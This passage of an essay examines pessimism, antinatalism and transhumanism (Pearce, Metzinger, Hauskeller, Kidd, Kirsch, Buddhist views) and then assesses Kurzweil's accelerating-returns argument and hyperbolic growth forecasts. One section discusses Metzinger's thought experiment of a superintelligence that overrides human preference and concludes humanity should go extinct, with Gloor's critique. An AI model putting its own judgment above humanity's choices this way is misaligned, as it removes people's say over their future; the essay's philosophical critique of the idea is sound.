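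The charge also depends on what Zapffe thought was bad. Moen thinks it was fundamentally suffering, and he has good evidence, because Zapffe constantly appealed to suffering and in a later work defended his position in terms of "hedonic welfare". But Moen allows that Zapffe may also have thought meaninglessness was bad in itself. In *On the Tragic*, Zapffe described a just world as one where everything has a plan and a meaning and turns out in a way everyone could accept. Moen thinks transhumanists could share this ideal. A change of mood would not create such a world, though it might make people stop asking for one.

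### Pearce against antinatalism

Pearce told Pfhorrest and colleagues that he is a "soft" antinatalist, that he accepts a version of the asymmetry and that he would not choose to have children. He thinks it is indefensible to bring someone into a life full of pain without their consent. But he rejects "hard" antinatalism, the proposal to end suffering by persuading everyone not to reproduce, because he thinks evolution would defeat it.

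Pearce's argument assumes that people inherit some of their tendency to become antinatalists. Those with a strong tendency are more likely to have no children, so the next generation descends mostly from people with a weaker one. If this continues, each generation is harder to persuade than the last. Pearce points to religious people, who have more children than secular people. Ligotti similarly suggested that pessimism may be weakly hereditary and getting weaker because it is a disadvantage, so that the genes of ordinary people might one day have "an everlasting triumph".

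Ideas can spread without being inherited. Celibate monks have kept their orders going for centuries by recruiting other people's children. But monks never needed everyone to join, whereas hard antinatalists do, and a small group that kept having children could eventually repopulate the Earth. Pearce's argument is therefore a persuasive objection to antinatalism as a plan, even if the genetic effect is weak. It doesn't show that antinatalism is false, because Benatar could agree that most people will always have children and still think that each of them does wrong.

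Pearce expects selection to favour his plan. If most parents chose to have children with genes for cheerfulness, genes for misery would become rarer, as genes for cystic fibrosis would if parents screened for them. This would not work yet, because the known variants affect mood too little.

Antinatalists also have to consider what would happen after the last human died. Moen notes that wild animals would go on starving and being eaten, and that there might be more of them without people occupying so much land. He argues that human extinction would also be a form of suppression, because it would remove the minds aware of the suffering and leave the suffering itself. People who care about suffering should use their intelligence to reduce it.

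An antinatalist can reply that human extinction would immediately end factory farming, and that people have so far done little for wild animals. Moen and Pearce's argument depends on future people doing much more to help animals than people do now, and not spreading suffering to places that have none. Ligotti hints at another solution, destroying all life on Earth. This would end the animals' suffering, but it would mean killing on an enormous scale, and most antinatalists want only to prevent new lives.

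People who think that only reducing suffering matters seem to have a reason to welcome such destruction. Pearce, who holds a view of this kind, disagrees because he thinks any policy that causes even slight disappointment, such as sadness at losing a glorious future, conflicts with the aim of abolishing all experience below zero. This reply is weak because that sadness would be tiny compared with the suffering that the destruction would prevent. He is more convincing when he says that his followers should support laws that protect life. People would suffer if they feared that their doctors might kill them to spare them pain, and nobody would co-operate with a movement that threatened them.

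### The risk of multiplying suffering

Technology powerful enough to abolish suffering could also create a great deal more of it. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes the smallest unit of conscious suffering as any moment in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. A human being can have only so many such moments in a lifetime, but if engineers made a conscious program that found its own existence painful or humiliating, people could run any number of copies. For this reason Metzinger has long opposed trying to create artificial consciousness, or even risking it. In *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, he goes further and calls for a ban on all AI research until people can be sure that conscious machines would not have hellish lives.

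Computers could multiply happiness in the same way, so the danger does not by itself show that the future will be bad on balance. It matters more to people who give suffering extra weight, as nearly all pessimists do, and it undermines the claim that pessimists have nothing to lose. Suppose, using the earlier values of −10 for life now, 0 for extinction and +20 for success, that an attempt at enhancement has a 50 per cent chance of success, a 2 per cent chance of a disaster worth −1,000, and otherwise ends in extinction. The average result is 0.5 × 20 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10, no better than life now. If people could choose a peaceful extinction instead, the attempt would be better only if the chance of disaster were below 1 per cent.

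The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that a pessimist who accepts Moen's reasoning can accept a risk of extinction and still be extremely cautious about a technology that might create minds in misery. Pearce says he takes some of these dangers seriously. He doubts that superintelligent machines will turn against people, but he is not at all optimistic that humanity will avoid nuclear war this century.

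### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

In his 2017 essay, Metzinger mainly asks what would happen if a machine far wiser than people agreed with the antinatalists. He presents this as a thought experiment and assigns it no probability. He wants to show only that one can describe such a machine without contradiction.

He begins by supposing that people have built a superintelligence and acknowledge that it surpasses them in every field, including moral reasoning. It is benevolent and respects their interests and values, so the usual fear of a machine with the wrong goals does not arise. It studies animals and people and learns that conscious creatures suffer and have their wishes frustrated much more often than they could ever discover for themselves. It also learns that hardly any of them reach even a neutral balance over their lives.

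The machine also finds that suffering and happiness are asymmetrical. People who are suffering feel an urgent need for change and a loss of control over themselves, and happiness has no equivalent. Most people already think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. The machine infers that, without fully realising it, they value reducing suffering above increasing joy. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and that humanity should peacefully come to an end by having no more children.

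Metzinger expects people to reject this conclusion, however good the arguments, and to declare war on the machine. He attributes this to "existence bias", which he calls the deepest human bias. We evolved to do almost anything to stay alive, and to treat survival as the default goal when uncertain. He connects this bias with what the Buddha called the craving for existence. The machine would have no such craving, and would not hesitate to end its own existence if it saw good reason to.

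Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, agrees that existence bias is a useful idea but argues that the thought experiment begs the question. Before a machine can work out what people value, its makers must decide how it should do so. If it learns from people's choices, it will see that they nearly always choose to live and treat this as one of their values, so it could never identify the choice as a bias. If it works out what people would want with better information and more consistent views, it must choose between many ways of resolving their inconsistencies, and these could lead to different answers. The makers would therefore have settled much of the result in advance.

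Gloor also objects that the machine considers only how lives feel and ignores people's goals. Someone who has had more pain than pleasure may still be glad to have raised a family or finished a book. Metzinger could treat this gladness as another product of existence bias, but he would then need a way to tell a bias from a value. He denies that moral facts exist, so he cannot say that people who want to live are mistaken about one. He can only say that they are mistaken by their own standards, and the wish to go on living is among the strongest of those standards.

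People can strongly desire something without endorsing that desire on reflection. Many smokers, for example, strongly want cigarettes but wish they didn't. Gloor suggests that we might accept the machine's conclusion if it could persuade us by argument alone, without trickery, that this was what we cared about. Metzinger's story excludes that test by assuming that most people could never be persuaded. Nor can he dismiss the love of life simply because it evolved. Pain also feels urgent because of evolution, since animals that ignored injuries died. If an evolutionary origin discredits the love of life, it casts the same doubt on the special weight that the machine gives to suffering.

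Metzinger stipulates the machine's authority, so it adds nothing to the case. Another writer could describe an equally wise machine which discovers that people remember insults longer than kindnesses and have better lives than they think. Both stories are consistent, and only evidence about actual lives could favour one over the other.

Metzinger admits that his claim about the balance of suffering might be false, or that people might be able to make it false. Meditation, new drugs or brain technology might give people lives worth living. The superintelligence might redesign their brains, or lead them to a state beyond pleasure and pain. He calls this "Scenario 2" and doubts it would be enough. Even if all 7.3 billion people became "vegan Buddhas", wild animals would go on suffering, and he thinks even a superintelligence probably could not free them.

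Gloor prefers Scenario 2 because people with very different values could support it, whereas almost everyone would resist universal antinatalism. He thinks those who care most about suffering should aim for a future with comparatively little of it, and should not object if other people want to keep some muscle aches and the occasional fright while rock climbing. He is more worried that an attempt at utopia might go slightly wrong and produce suffering on an astronomical scale, so he asks for safeguards to stop small mistakes from having such results.

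Metzinger ends by asking what people would do if the machine told them that only their extinction was justified. They could ask it why it had ruled out Scenario 2. In his story, the machine understands the brain mechanisms that make people cling to life, so it should also understand those that make them suffer. Its advice to stop having children would follow from its concern for people's interests only if it could explain why it could not change the mechanisms of suffering, or why trying would be too dangerous.

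## Critics who reject both transhumanism and pessimism

Some critics think transhumanists and pessimists both misjudge human life from the start. Sandel, Habermas and Agar objected to particular ways of changing people, whereas Michael Hauskeller, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, objects to the dissatisfaction behind the wish to change them. In *The delusion behind upgrading humanity or ending it*, he argues that transhumanists and antinatalists both start from the belief that human life in its present state is "not good enough" and disagree only about the remedy.

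He accepts that life is very bad for a great many people, and mentions the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and a news report that one in three children in the north of England lives in poverty. But he thinks people want a "healthy dose" of suffering and setbacks and would not want to get rid of them completely.

### Why the possibility of loss might matter

Hauskeller (2019), in *Ephemeroi*, explains what people would lose if they were no longer vulnerable. The title is an ancient Greek name for human beings that means "those who live only for a day". Damaging a car doesn't harm it, because its existence doesn't matter to it. People can be harmed because they have bodies and care what happens to them. Hauskeller writes that immortal gods do not care, because they have nothing to lose. Love also makes people vulnerable, since it ties their happiness to someone else's fate, and they would be much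 safer if they stopped loving one another. He thinks a good life is an adventure, and asks what kind of adventure it would be if nothing could be lost.

Hauskeller also denies that living longer would make life more meaningful. In his view, people find their lives meaningless because the things they can do seem hardly worth doing, and more time would not change that. Benatar thinks people face a "human predicament" because life and death are both bad. Hauskeller replies that only those who accept both premises face a predicament. He regards death as a loss that comes with living, and recommends what he calls poise, the strength of someone who can be hurt but is not afraid of it.

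To Hauskeller, transhumanists seem to lack this strength. He compares them to Ivan Ilych, the dying man in Leo Tolstoy's novella, who has always known that everyone dies but is horrified to find that this includes him. He also compares them to a pampered child complaining that it is not God. These comparisons may fit some transhumanists, but they do not show that transhumanists are wrong about death. Ivan's family stay calm because they are not dying, and he sees more clearly than they do what he is about to lose.

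Hauskeller's argument about loss has a gap. Plausibly, something matters to you only if losing it would be bad for you, but it doesn't follow that you must be in real danger of losing it. Parents who vaccinate their daughter against measles are less likely to lose her, and they don't love her any less. The argument does count against a life of perfect safety, but the technologies that transhumanists propose, including de Grey's therapies, would not provide one. Someone who had stopped ageing could still die in an accident, lose a friend or fail at their life's work.

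### Whether contented people are mistaken

Hauskeller also complains that both camps think ordinary life is worse than it is. In *Anti-natalism, Pollyannaism, and Asymmetry* (2022), he answers Benatar's claim that cheerful people greatly overestimate how good their lives are. He thinks Benatar assumes without justification that a life may not be worth living even when the person living it feels that it is.

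Some evidence suggests that people's overall verdicts on their lives differ from their experience at particular moments. Vinding's *Narrative Self-Deception* describes a pilot study in which Metzinger contacted students on their mobile phones at random times and asked whether they would choose to relive the experience they had just had. But people can have many reasons for not wanting to repeat a moment. A student on a bus may not want to repeat the journey but still be glad to be going to see a friend. The question measures how much people enjoy separate moments, which is only part of what they judge when they say their lives are worth living.

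Hauskeller also offers an alternative to Benatar's argument from asymmetry. He agrees with Benatar that it is wrong to create miserable people and not wrong to leave happy people uncreated. He argues that this is because we have obligations to people who exist or will exist, but none to merely possible people. On this view, having children is neither forbidden nor required, and it does not follow that any of us would have been better off never existing.

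### How much suffering is a healthy dose?

Hauskeller gives an example that challenges his own view of suffering. In 1929 George Orwell spent several weeks in a French public hospital where doctors treated patients without speaking to them and people died alone. Two nurses strapped a mustard poultice tightly to his chest. For the first five minutes the pain was severe but seemed bearable. For the next five it seemed unbearable, but he could not take the poultice off. Men from the ward gathered to watch, because this was one of their favourite entertainments. Hauskeller says that such indifference removes sufferers from the shared world that people need for their lives to feel meaningful. Vulnerability can therefore isolate people as well as connect them, and extreme suffering may destroy the meaning that moderate suffering is supposed to support.

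He could say that a healthy dose excludes suffering like this, but nobody controls how much each person suffers. One person has a few disappointments and a broken heart, while another is tortured or dies slowly in childhood. If moderate suffering is good for people, that is a reason to remove the excess, and a transhumanist who wanted to do only that could agree with him.

The idea of a healthy dose of suffering works even less well against antinatalists, because parents cannot choose how much their child will suffer. Hauskeller's account of obligation adds to this difficulty, because if we have obligations to everyone who will exist, we have them to the children who will be born to terrible lives. To defend having children, he also has to show that parents may risk such a life on a child's behalf.

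People might also value vulnerability only because they have never been able to escape it. Hauskeller points out that ageing, pain and death have always been part of human life and that people have lived with them "just fine". But people who could do nothing about death had good reason to make peace with it, whether or not it was good for them. Attitudes can change quickly once there is a choice. In *The End Is Only the Beginning*, published in The American Scholar, the American poet and critic Adam Kirsch gives the example of in vitro fertilisation. Many people found "test tube babies" sinister when the first was born in 1978. Some eight million births later, many insurers pay for it like any other treatment.

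Even the taste for adventure may depend on safety. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) quotes the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay, who observed in 1848 that strangers could enjoy the lakes and waterfalls of the Scottish Highlands only once there were roads, bridges and inns, and little danger of being murdered.

An attitude can begin as a way of coping and still be correct, so none of this proves Hauskeller wrong. His remarks about pampered children have the same weakness: they might explain why transhumanists hate death, but they don't show that hating it is a mistake. A better approach is to apply Bostrom and Ord's reversal test to loss and ask whether he would want people to be more vulnerable than they are now. Before modern medicine, parents could expect to lose some of their children, and hardly anyone would bring that back to make family life more meaningful. Hauskeller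 therefore needs to explain why the remaining losses are valuable when the ones medicine has already prevented were not.

### Do transhumanists think life is bad?

Calling life "not good enough" can mean that it is not worth living, or that it is worth living but falls short of what it could be. Pessimists who follow Zapffe believe the first. Transhumanists need to believe only the second, and many of them, including Yudkowsky, think life is so good that they want much more of it, which does not usually mean they are dissatisfied with what they have. The Australian philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Kirsch's essay in The American Scholar, writes that he loves humanity for its "capacity to flourish".

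Hauskeller partly concedes this. He jokes that transhumanists are the true conservatives, because they want the young to stay young and the living to stay alive, and he says this shows "a keen appreciation of the value of living". He can still object that people who are always looking ahead to a better life will fail to enjoy the one they have. That would be a criticism of their temperament, and would apply equally to ambitious people with no interest in technology.

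Some people do hold the shared premise, such as Pearce with his "soft" antinatalism. Moen's argument for enhancement also starts from it, though he only borrows it from Zapffe.

Some antinatalists reject the premise too. An antinatalist writing on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, accepts that Benatar's antinatalism comes from his pessimism but denies that antinatalists must share his view that even the best lives are very bad. Someone could think most lives go well and still believe parents have no right to gamble with a child who cannot consent. Hauskeller's diagnosis therefore fits particular members of both camps, but a person can hold either position without fitting it.

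### Kidd on misanthropy

Ian James Kidd, a philosopher at the University of Nottingham, looks for the shared premise in a judgement about how people behave. In *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, he defines misanthropy as a systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be. A misanthrope in this sense need not hate anybody. Kidd describes four stances such people have taken, which he calls the Enemy, the Fugitive, the Activist and the Quietist.

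Kidd's "Transhumanism and Misanthropy", published in *Daily Philosophy*, argues that much of transhumanism is fundamentally misanthropic. Kidd says transhumanists and misanthropes agree that human conduct is dreadful and that human nature is the cause. On this view, our bodies give us appetites and fears that make us greedy and cowardly, we reason badly, especially about the distant consequences of our actions, and we inherited our tribalism and aggression from other primates. If this is right, no political reform or moral teaching could do enough, and the morally best world would contain no humans. Transhumanists then propose to replace us with cleverer and more virtuous beings. Kidd thinks their cheerful talk of "upgrades" hides this condemnation of humanity.

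Kidd's claim differs from Hauskeller's because a life can be good for the person living it and bad for everyone else. A rich man who enjoys being cruel has no complaint about his own life, but a misanthrope would count him as evidence against humankind. Kidd is sceptical of transhumanism, but he is closer to the pessimists than Hauskeller is because he is willing to pass a harsh moral judgement on humankind.

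The philosopher David E. Cooper doubts that transhumanists must share that judgement. In *A World Beyond Us*, Cooper (2023) suggests that they see humanity as immature, much as Immanuel Kant saw people before the Enlightenment, rather than as evil. He adds that if people were as greedy and short-sighted as misanthropes believe, nobody could trust them to design their successors.

Ord complains that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid fatal mistakes, which supports Cooper. Huxley also dwelt more on people's ignorance and misery than on their wickedness. Kidd's account best fits those who want to use technology to make people morally better. They still face Cooper's difficulty, since flawed people would have to decide what counts as better.

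### Kirsch and Zandbergen on the end of humanity

In his Atlantic article *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, Kirsch compares transhumanists with a different group of pessimists, the "Anthropocene anti-humanists", who believe that people are destroying both nature and themselves and deserve to disappear. Transhumanists admire the science and technology that these writers blame, but Kirsch argues that both groups look forward to worlds "from which we have disappeared, and rightfully so". He thinks they appeal to people who want an absolute moral purpose, because they ask humanity to give its existence meaning by sacrificing itself.

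Kirsch also notes that anti-humanists think the universe can have meaning without any consciousness in it, while transhumanists think it needs minds, though not necessarily human ones. This is why transhumanists worry so much about extinction, which would be a disaster if it came before humanity had produced its successors. Kirsch places Benatar among the anti-humanists because Benatar welcomes a world without people. But Benatar's two main arguments are about the harm people suffer by being born, and do not depend on whether humanity damages nature.

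Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer who defends transhumanism, calls the comparison a false symmetry. New forms of life do not have to wipe out the old ones. When cells with nuclei evolved, bacteria survived and found new places to live, and birds flourished alongside mammals. Posthumans could likewise share the future with ordinary humans, and he says most actual transhumanists neither want nor expect ordinary humans to die out. Even if ordinary humans did, their values might survive in their descendants.

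The biology shows that replacement is not inevitable, which is enough to refute the claim that transhumanism as such calls for a world without humans. But it doesn't show that people would be safe, since many species have died out after a more capable competitor arrived. Kirsch's description also fits some people. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) discusses "AI successionists", who hope that machines will replace humanity.

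Kirsch offers less than Hauskeller in defence of ordinary life. He rejects the best-known conservative defence, the bioethicist Leon Kass's claim that our disgust at things like cloning expresses a wisdom we cannot put into words. He points out that people once felt the same disgust at homosexuality and interracial marriage. But *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review in The New Atlantis, complains that Kirsch's own humanism gives him very little basis for answering the anti-humanists. According to Kidd's *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, Kirsch recommends small personal acts of withdrawal, moderation and careful stewardship.

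In *Morality's Collapse*, Robbert Zandbergen (2021) argues that antinatalism and transhumanism both descend from the radical humanism of the Enlightenment, and that philosophers now have a responsibility to end that project. Both would overcome the human, antinatalists by steering humanity towards a chosen extinction and transhumanists by helping people flourish beyond every present limit.

Descent from the same tradition does not prove that two views share a premise, because people can draw opposite conclusions from that tradition. Transhumanists claim humanist forebears and like to quote Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, published in 1496, in which God tells human beings to shape themselves as they prefer. But Pico was celebrating what human beings could do, and his speech does not support the view that they should stop existing.

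Zandbergen sees only these two ways forward, and Ćirković also thinks any middle position is unstable. Ćirković argues that people and their cultures will keep evolving, so a humanist who wanted to keep humanity as it is would have to stop research into AI or the settlement of space. That is a problem for someone who wants human nature to stay the same, but Hauskeller says only that life is already good enough to be worth living. He can believe that and still expect life to change.

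### The Buddhist alternative

Buddhists agree with the pessimists that all ordinary life is unsatisfactory in some way, but they don't propose that people redesign themselves or stop having children. *Classic and Euro-Transhumanist Approaches to Dukkha and Suffering* (Schussler, 2026) compares their view with Pearce's and Kurzweil's. "Dukkha" covers suffering, frustration and general unsatisfactoriness. According to the Buddha's Four Truths, life involves dukkha, dukkha has a cause, it can end, and there is a path that ends it. The cause is craving, together with ignorance of how things are. Everything changes and there is no permanent self, but people cling to things and to themselves as though both would last.

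The Buddhist path consists of ethical conduct, meditation and a correct understanding of the world. A man who understood that his holiday had to end could enjoy it without clinging to it. If he also stopped believing in a permanent self, he would no longer fear losing one. Parfit similarly held that identity is not what matters, but he argued from cases of duplication rather than from meditation.

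Buddhists distinguish three kinds of dukkha, and biotechnology would affect them differently.

| Kind of dukkha | What it includes | What Pearce's plan could do |
|---|---|---|
| The suffering of suffering | Birth, sickness, ageing and death | Prevent much of it, if the treatments worked |
| The suffering of change | Happiness that turns to sorrow because it does not last | Make losses feel less bad, though things would still end |
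| The suffering of conditioning | The dissatisfaction that comes from ignorance and attachment | Nothing, on the traditional view |

Schussler argues that Pearce treats only the first kind, because he sees suffering as a product of evolution located in the body. This understates Pearce's proposal. If moods never fell below zero, the end of a happy time would no longer hurt, which would deal with much of the second kind too. A traditional Buddhist would answer that people in this state would still be clinging and ignorant of what they are. That objection is serious for someone who values enlightenment for its own sake, but it is hard to see why it would matter to someone who cares only about how life feels.

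Uploading fits Buddhism much less well. Kurzweil thinks of a person as a pattern of information that a computer could preserve, but in traditional Buddhist terms, preserving the self forever would prolong the attachment that causes dukkha. Antinatalism fails for a related reason, since Buddhists who believe in rebirth think that ignorance and craving lead to further lives, and having no children would not free anyone from rebirth.

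Some Buddhists want to combine the two approaches. The American sociologist James Hughes, whom Schussler discusses, suggests that brain implants and mood-altering drugs could serve as "temporary spiritual training wheels" for people learning self-control and compassion. Because he does not believe in a permanent self, he does not object to people editing or merging uploads.

The philosopher Stefan Sorgner borrows the word dukkha but drops the hope of escaping suffering. In his "Euro-Transhumanism", he accepts gene editing and other treatments as practical ways to reduce suffering, and looks for what he calls "as-good-as-it-gets" solutions. Following Friedrich Nietzsche, he thinks rare moments can be so fulfilling that they are worth all the suffering in a life. His view is close to Hauskeller's healthy dose, but he is more enthusiastic about technology. It also has the same limit, because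 some people die in agony without ever having had such a moment.

Schussler fears that art would become sterile if nobody suffered, citing Beethoven's deafness and Van Gogh's distress. These examples do not show that suffering made either man a great artist. Most people who suffer as they did produce no masterpieces, and Beethoven was already an accomplished composer before he lost his hearing.

One clear advantage of Buddhist practice over the transhumanists' plans is that people can try it now. But it takes years of discipline, and Sorgner thinks it is unrealistic to rely on spiritual practice alone against an illness such as cancer. Animals and small children in severe pain cannot learn to meditate.

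## The argument from accelerating progress, and its record of forecasts

Most of the technology that transhumanists hope for does not exist yet. Kurzweil expects it soon because he thinks progress is accelerating towards a Singularity, by which he means a rupture in human history.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

People use each generation of tools to make the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers built with older ones. Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that progress therefore grows exponentially. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, which would make it about a thousand times faster after a century. By his figures, the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate.

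He knew that no single method improves for ever. A technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. But he thought that when one method nears its limit, inventors turn to another, and that the successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. His main evidence was the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines built during the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2000.

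Kurzweil also gave a simple model in which *V* is computing power per dollar and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Then *dW/dt* = *cW*, where *c* is a constant, and both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. The model assumes that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know, so it fails if discoveries get harder to make.

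An exponential curve has no point at which it suddenly turns upward, so Kurzweil based his dates on a comparison between computing power and his estimate of what human brains can do. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), though he told the *Guardian* that year that AI might need a few years beyond 2029 to match the best humans at some skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

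In 2001, Kurzweil forecast that supercomputers would match the brain's capacity, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second, by 2010. They did so in 2013. He also expected $1,000 to buy the same capacity around 2023. A leading graphics card that year cost about $1,600 and did some 83 trillion standard calculations a second, so capacity per dollar was roughly 400 times lower than he forecast. The coarser arithmetic that AI programs can use narrows the gap to a factor of about fifty. Kurzweil had said that even large errors would shift his dates by only a few years, but that depends on the doubling time. Making up a factor of 400 takes nearly nine doublings, which means about nine years if capacity per dollar doubles every year and almost eighteen if it doubles every two years.

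### Does the trend have to continue?

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. The two look almost identical until growth begins to slow, so no one can tell from past data which one a technology is following. Kurzweil can accept that each technology follows an S-curve and reply that a new one will take over. That has happened repeatedly in computing, but it does not always happen. Airliners got much faster when jets replaced propellers, yet passengers today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. This is a problem for Kurzweil because he applied his law to all technology. He also expected three-dimensional circuits to succeed flat chips, whereas much of the later gain came from running many processors in parallel.

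In 2021 Modis added that the exponential trend implied five milestones in the previous twenty years as important as the transistor or the internet, and that he could find none. He wrote this before the release of ChatGPT, and people often recognise a milestone only long afterwards.

The same difficulty affects one of Kurzweil's best-known charts, which plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer and shows the gaps between them shrinking. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered with lists of milestones from fifteen other sources, which showed the same pattern. But everyone who makes such a list knows the recent past in more detail. If a historian picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps shrink from 9,000 years to 900 and then 90, even if progress has been steady. The writer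 Kevin Kelly pointed out that a chart of this kind would make the Singularity look imminent in whatever year somebody drew it. The computing data are better evidence, because anyone can measure a machine's speed and price.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in 2011. They argued that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI without the right software, and that researchers would need a deep scientific understanding of human thought before they could write it. They expected a "complexity brake", in which scientists would find the mind more complicated as they learned more about it, making further progress harder.

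Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because the human genome, which contains the instructions for growing it, fits into about 50 million bytes without its repetitions, and because the brain repeats the same basic wiring patterns many times. This reply is weaker than it sounds. Short instructions can still be very hard to understand, and the genome produces a brain only through a long process of growth and learning, which scientists would also have to work out.

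Events also went against Allen and Greaves because engineers built today's language models by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, without first understanding human thought. The brake may well exist in neuroscience, where nobody can yet explain how a brain thinks, but it did not stop AI. By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 now looks much more believable than it did in 2005, although he thought copying the brain's design was the most compelling route to it.

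### From faster computers to a faster economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the American economist William Nordhaus (2017) calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. But he denied that such rapid progress in computing must speed up the whole economy, because people need food as well as information, and producers also need labour, energy and materials.

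Nordhaus defines a Singularity as economic growth that accelerates without limit. He argues that it depends on how easily information can replace other things, measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, people buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that its share of total spending rises, and the economy increasingly grows at computing's pace. If it is below 1, that share falls even as computing improves, and slow-changing activities such as nursing and haircuts hold growth back. Substitution by consumers could speed up growth, but only substitution in production, with computers replacing workers, could make growth accelerate without limit.

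Nordhaus examined consumers' behaviour using American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest generally took a smaller share of people's money, which suggests an elasticity below 1. For production, he simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that made capital 10 per cent more productive each year. *Failed Singularity Model*, by the economist Robin Hanson, explains that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. Hanson counts six predictions that Nordhaus drew from his theory, and says the data contradicted four. Productivity growth, for example, should have been rising but was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Nordhaus's conclusion that there will be no economic singularity before 2100.

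These tests are good evidence that no such acceleration had begun by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about the 2040s, because Nordhaus's data predate today's AI, which can do many more of the tasks people are paid for. His distinction still applies, since an AI that transforms mathematics may do little for growth if the economy is short of nurses or electricity.

### The population forecast for November 2026

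A trend can also fit centuries of data and then fail. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois studied world population growth. They thought that because people, unlike most animals, can communicate and co-operate, a larger population would better overcome natural dangers and would grow at a faster percentage rate.

The equation for such growth is *dA/dt* = *kA^p*, where *A* is the growing quantity and *k* is a constant. If the growth exponent *p* is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. If *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For population, the estimate of *p* was about 2. With that exponent, the population was roughly 180 billion divided by the years left until late 2026, so it doubled whenever the remaining time halved.

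This formula fitted 24 population estimates, covering nearly 2,000 years, with a typical error of only 7 per cent. The three scientists announced that population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They put the uncertainty at about five years either way, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The full formula gives these figures for the middle of each year:

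| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The forecast was fairly accurate for three decades and, if anything, too low. In 1987 the American systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. The actual population began to drop below the forecast around 1993. On the predicted date, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to UN projections reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3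 billion in the mid-2080s.

The formula predicted population growth of 2.1 per cent a year in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Growth instead peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and then declined, to an expected 0.83 per cent in 2026. For most of history, people who learned to produce more food raised more surviving children, who could make further discoveries. In the twentieth century families became richer and had fewer children, which ended this feedback loop. The formula's close fit to earlier data did not indicate that this would happen, because the loop had operated throughout the period the data covered.

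Yakovenko found that population followed one curve until about 1700 and a much steeper one from then until 2000. The earlier curve, if extended, reaches infinity in the year 3130. His replacement formula has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030. That peak already looks too low, although he fitted the formula to World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's.

The philosopher David Thorstad says in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that believers in a Singularity must show both that fast growth is happening now and that it will continue while intelligence increases many times over. However, the population forecast may have failed for a reason that does not apply to AI. The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *1960* (2019) that the old acceleration ended when growing wealth stopped producing more people and therefore more researchers. If companies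 can turn money directly into artificial researchers, they could restore this feedback loop without population growth.

### World output and the year 2047

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the researcher David Roodman used the value of everything the world produces instead of population. He estimated that annual output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, at constant prices. A hyperbolic curve with *p* a little over 1.5 fits the series very well. The curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and infinity in 2047.

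To account for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, Roodman added random shocks to the model and ran it thousands of times. He hoped this would make infinity avoidable, but in runs starting from 2019 an eventual explosion was practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either way.

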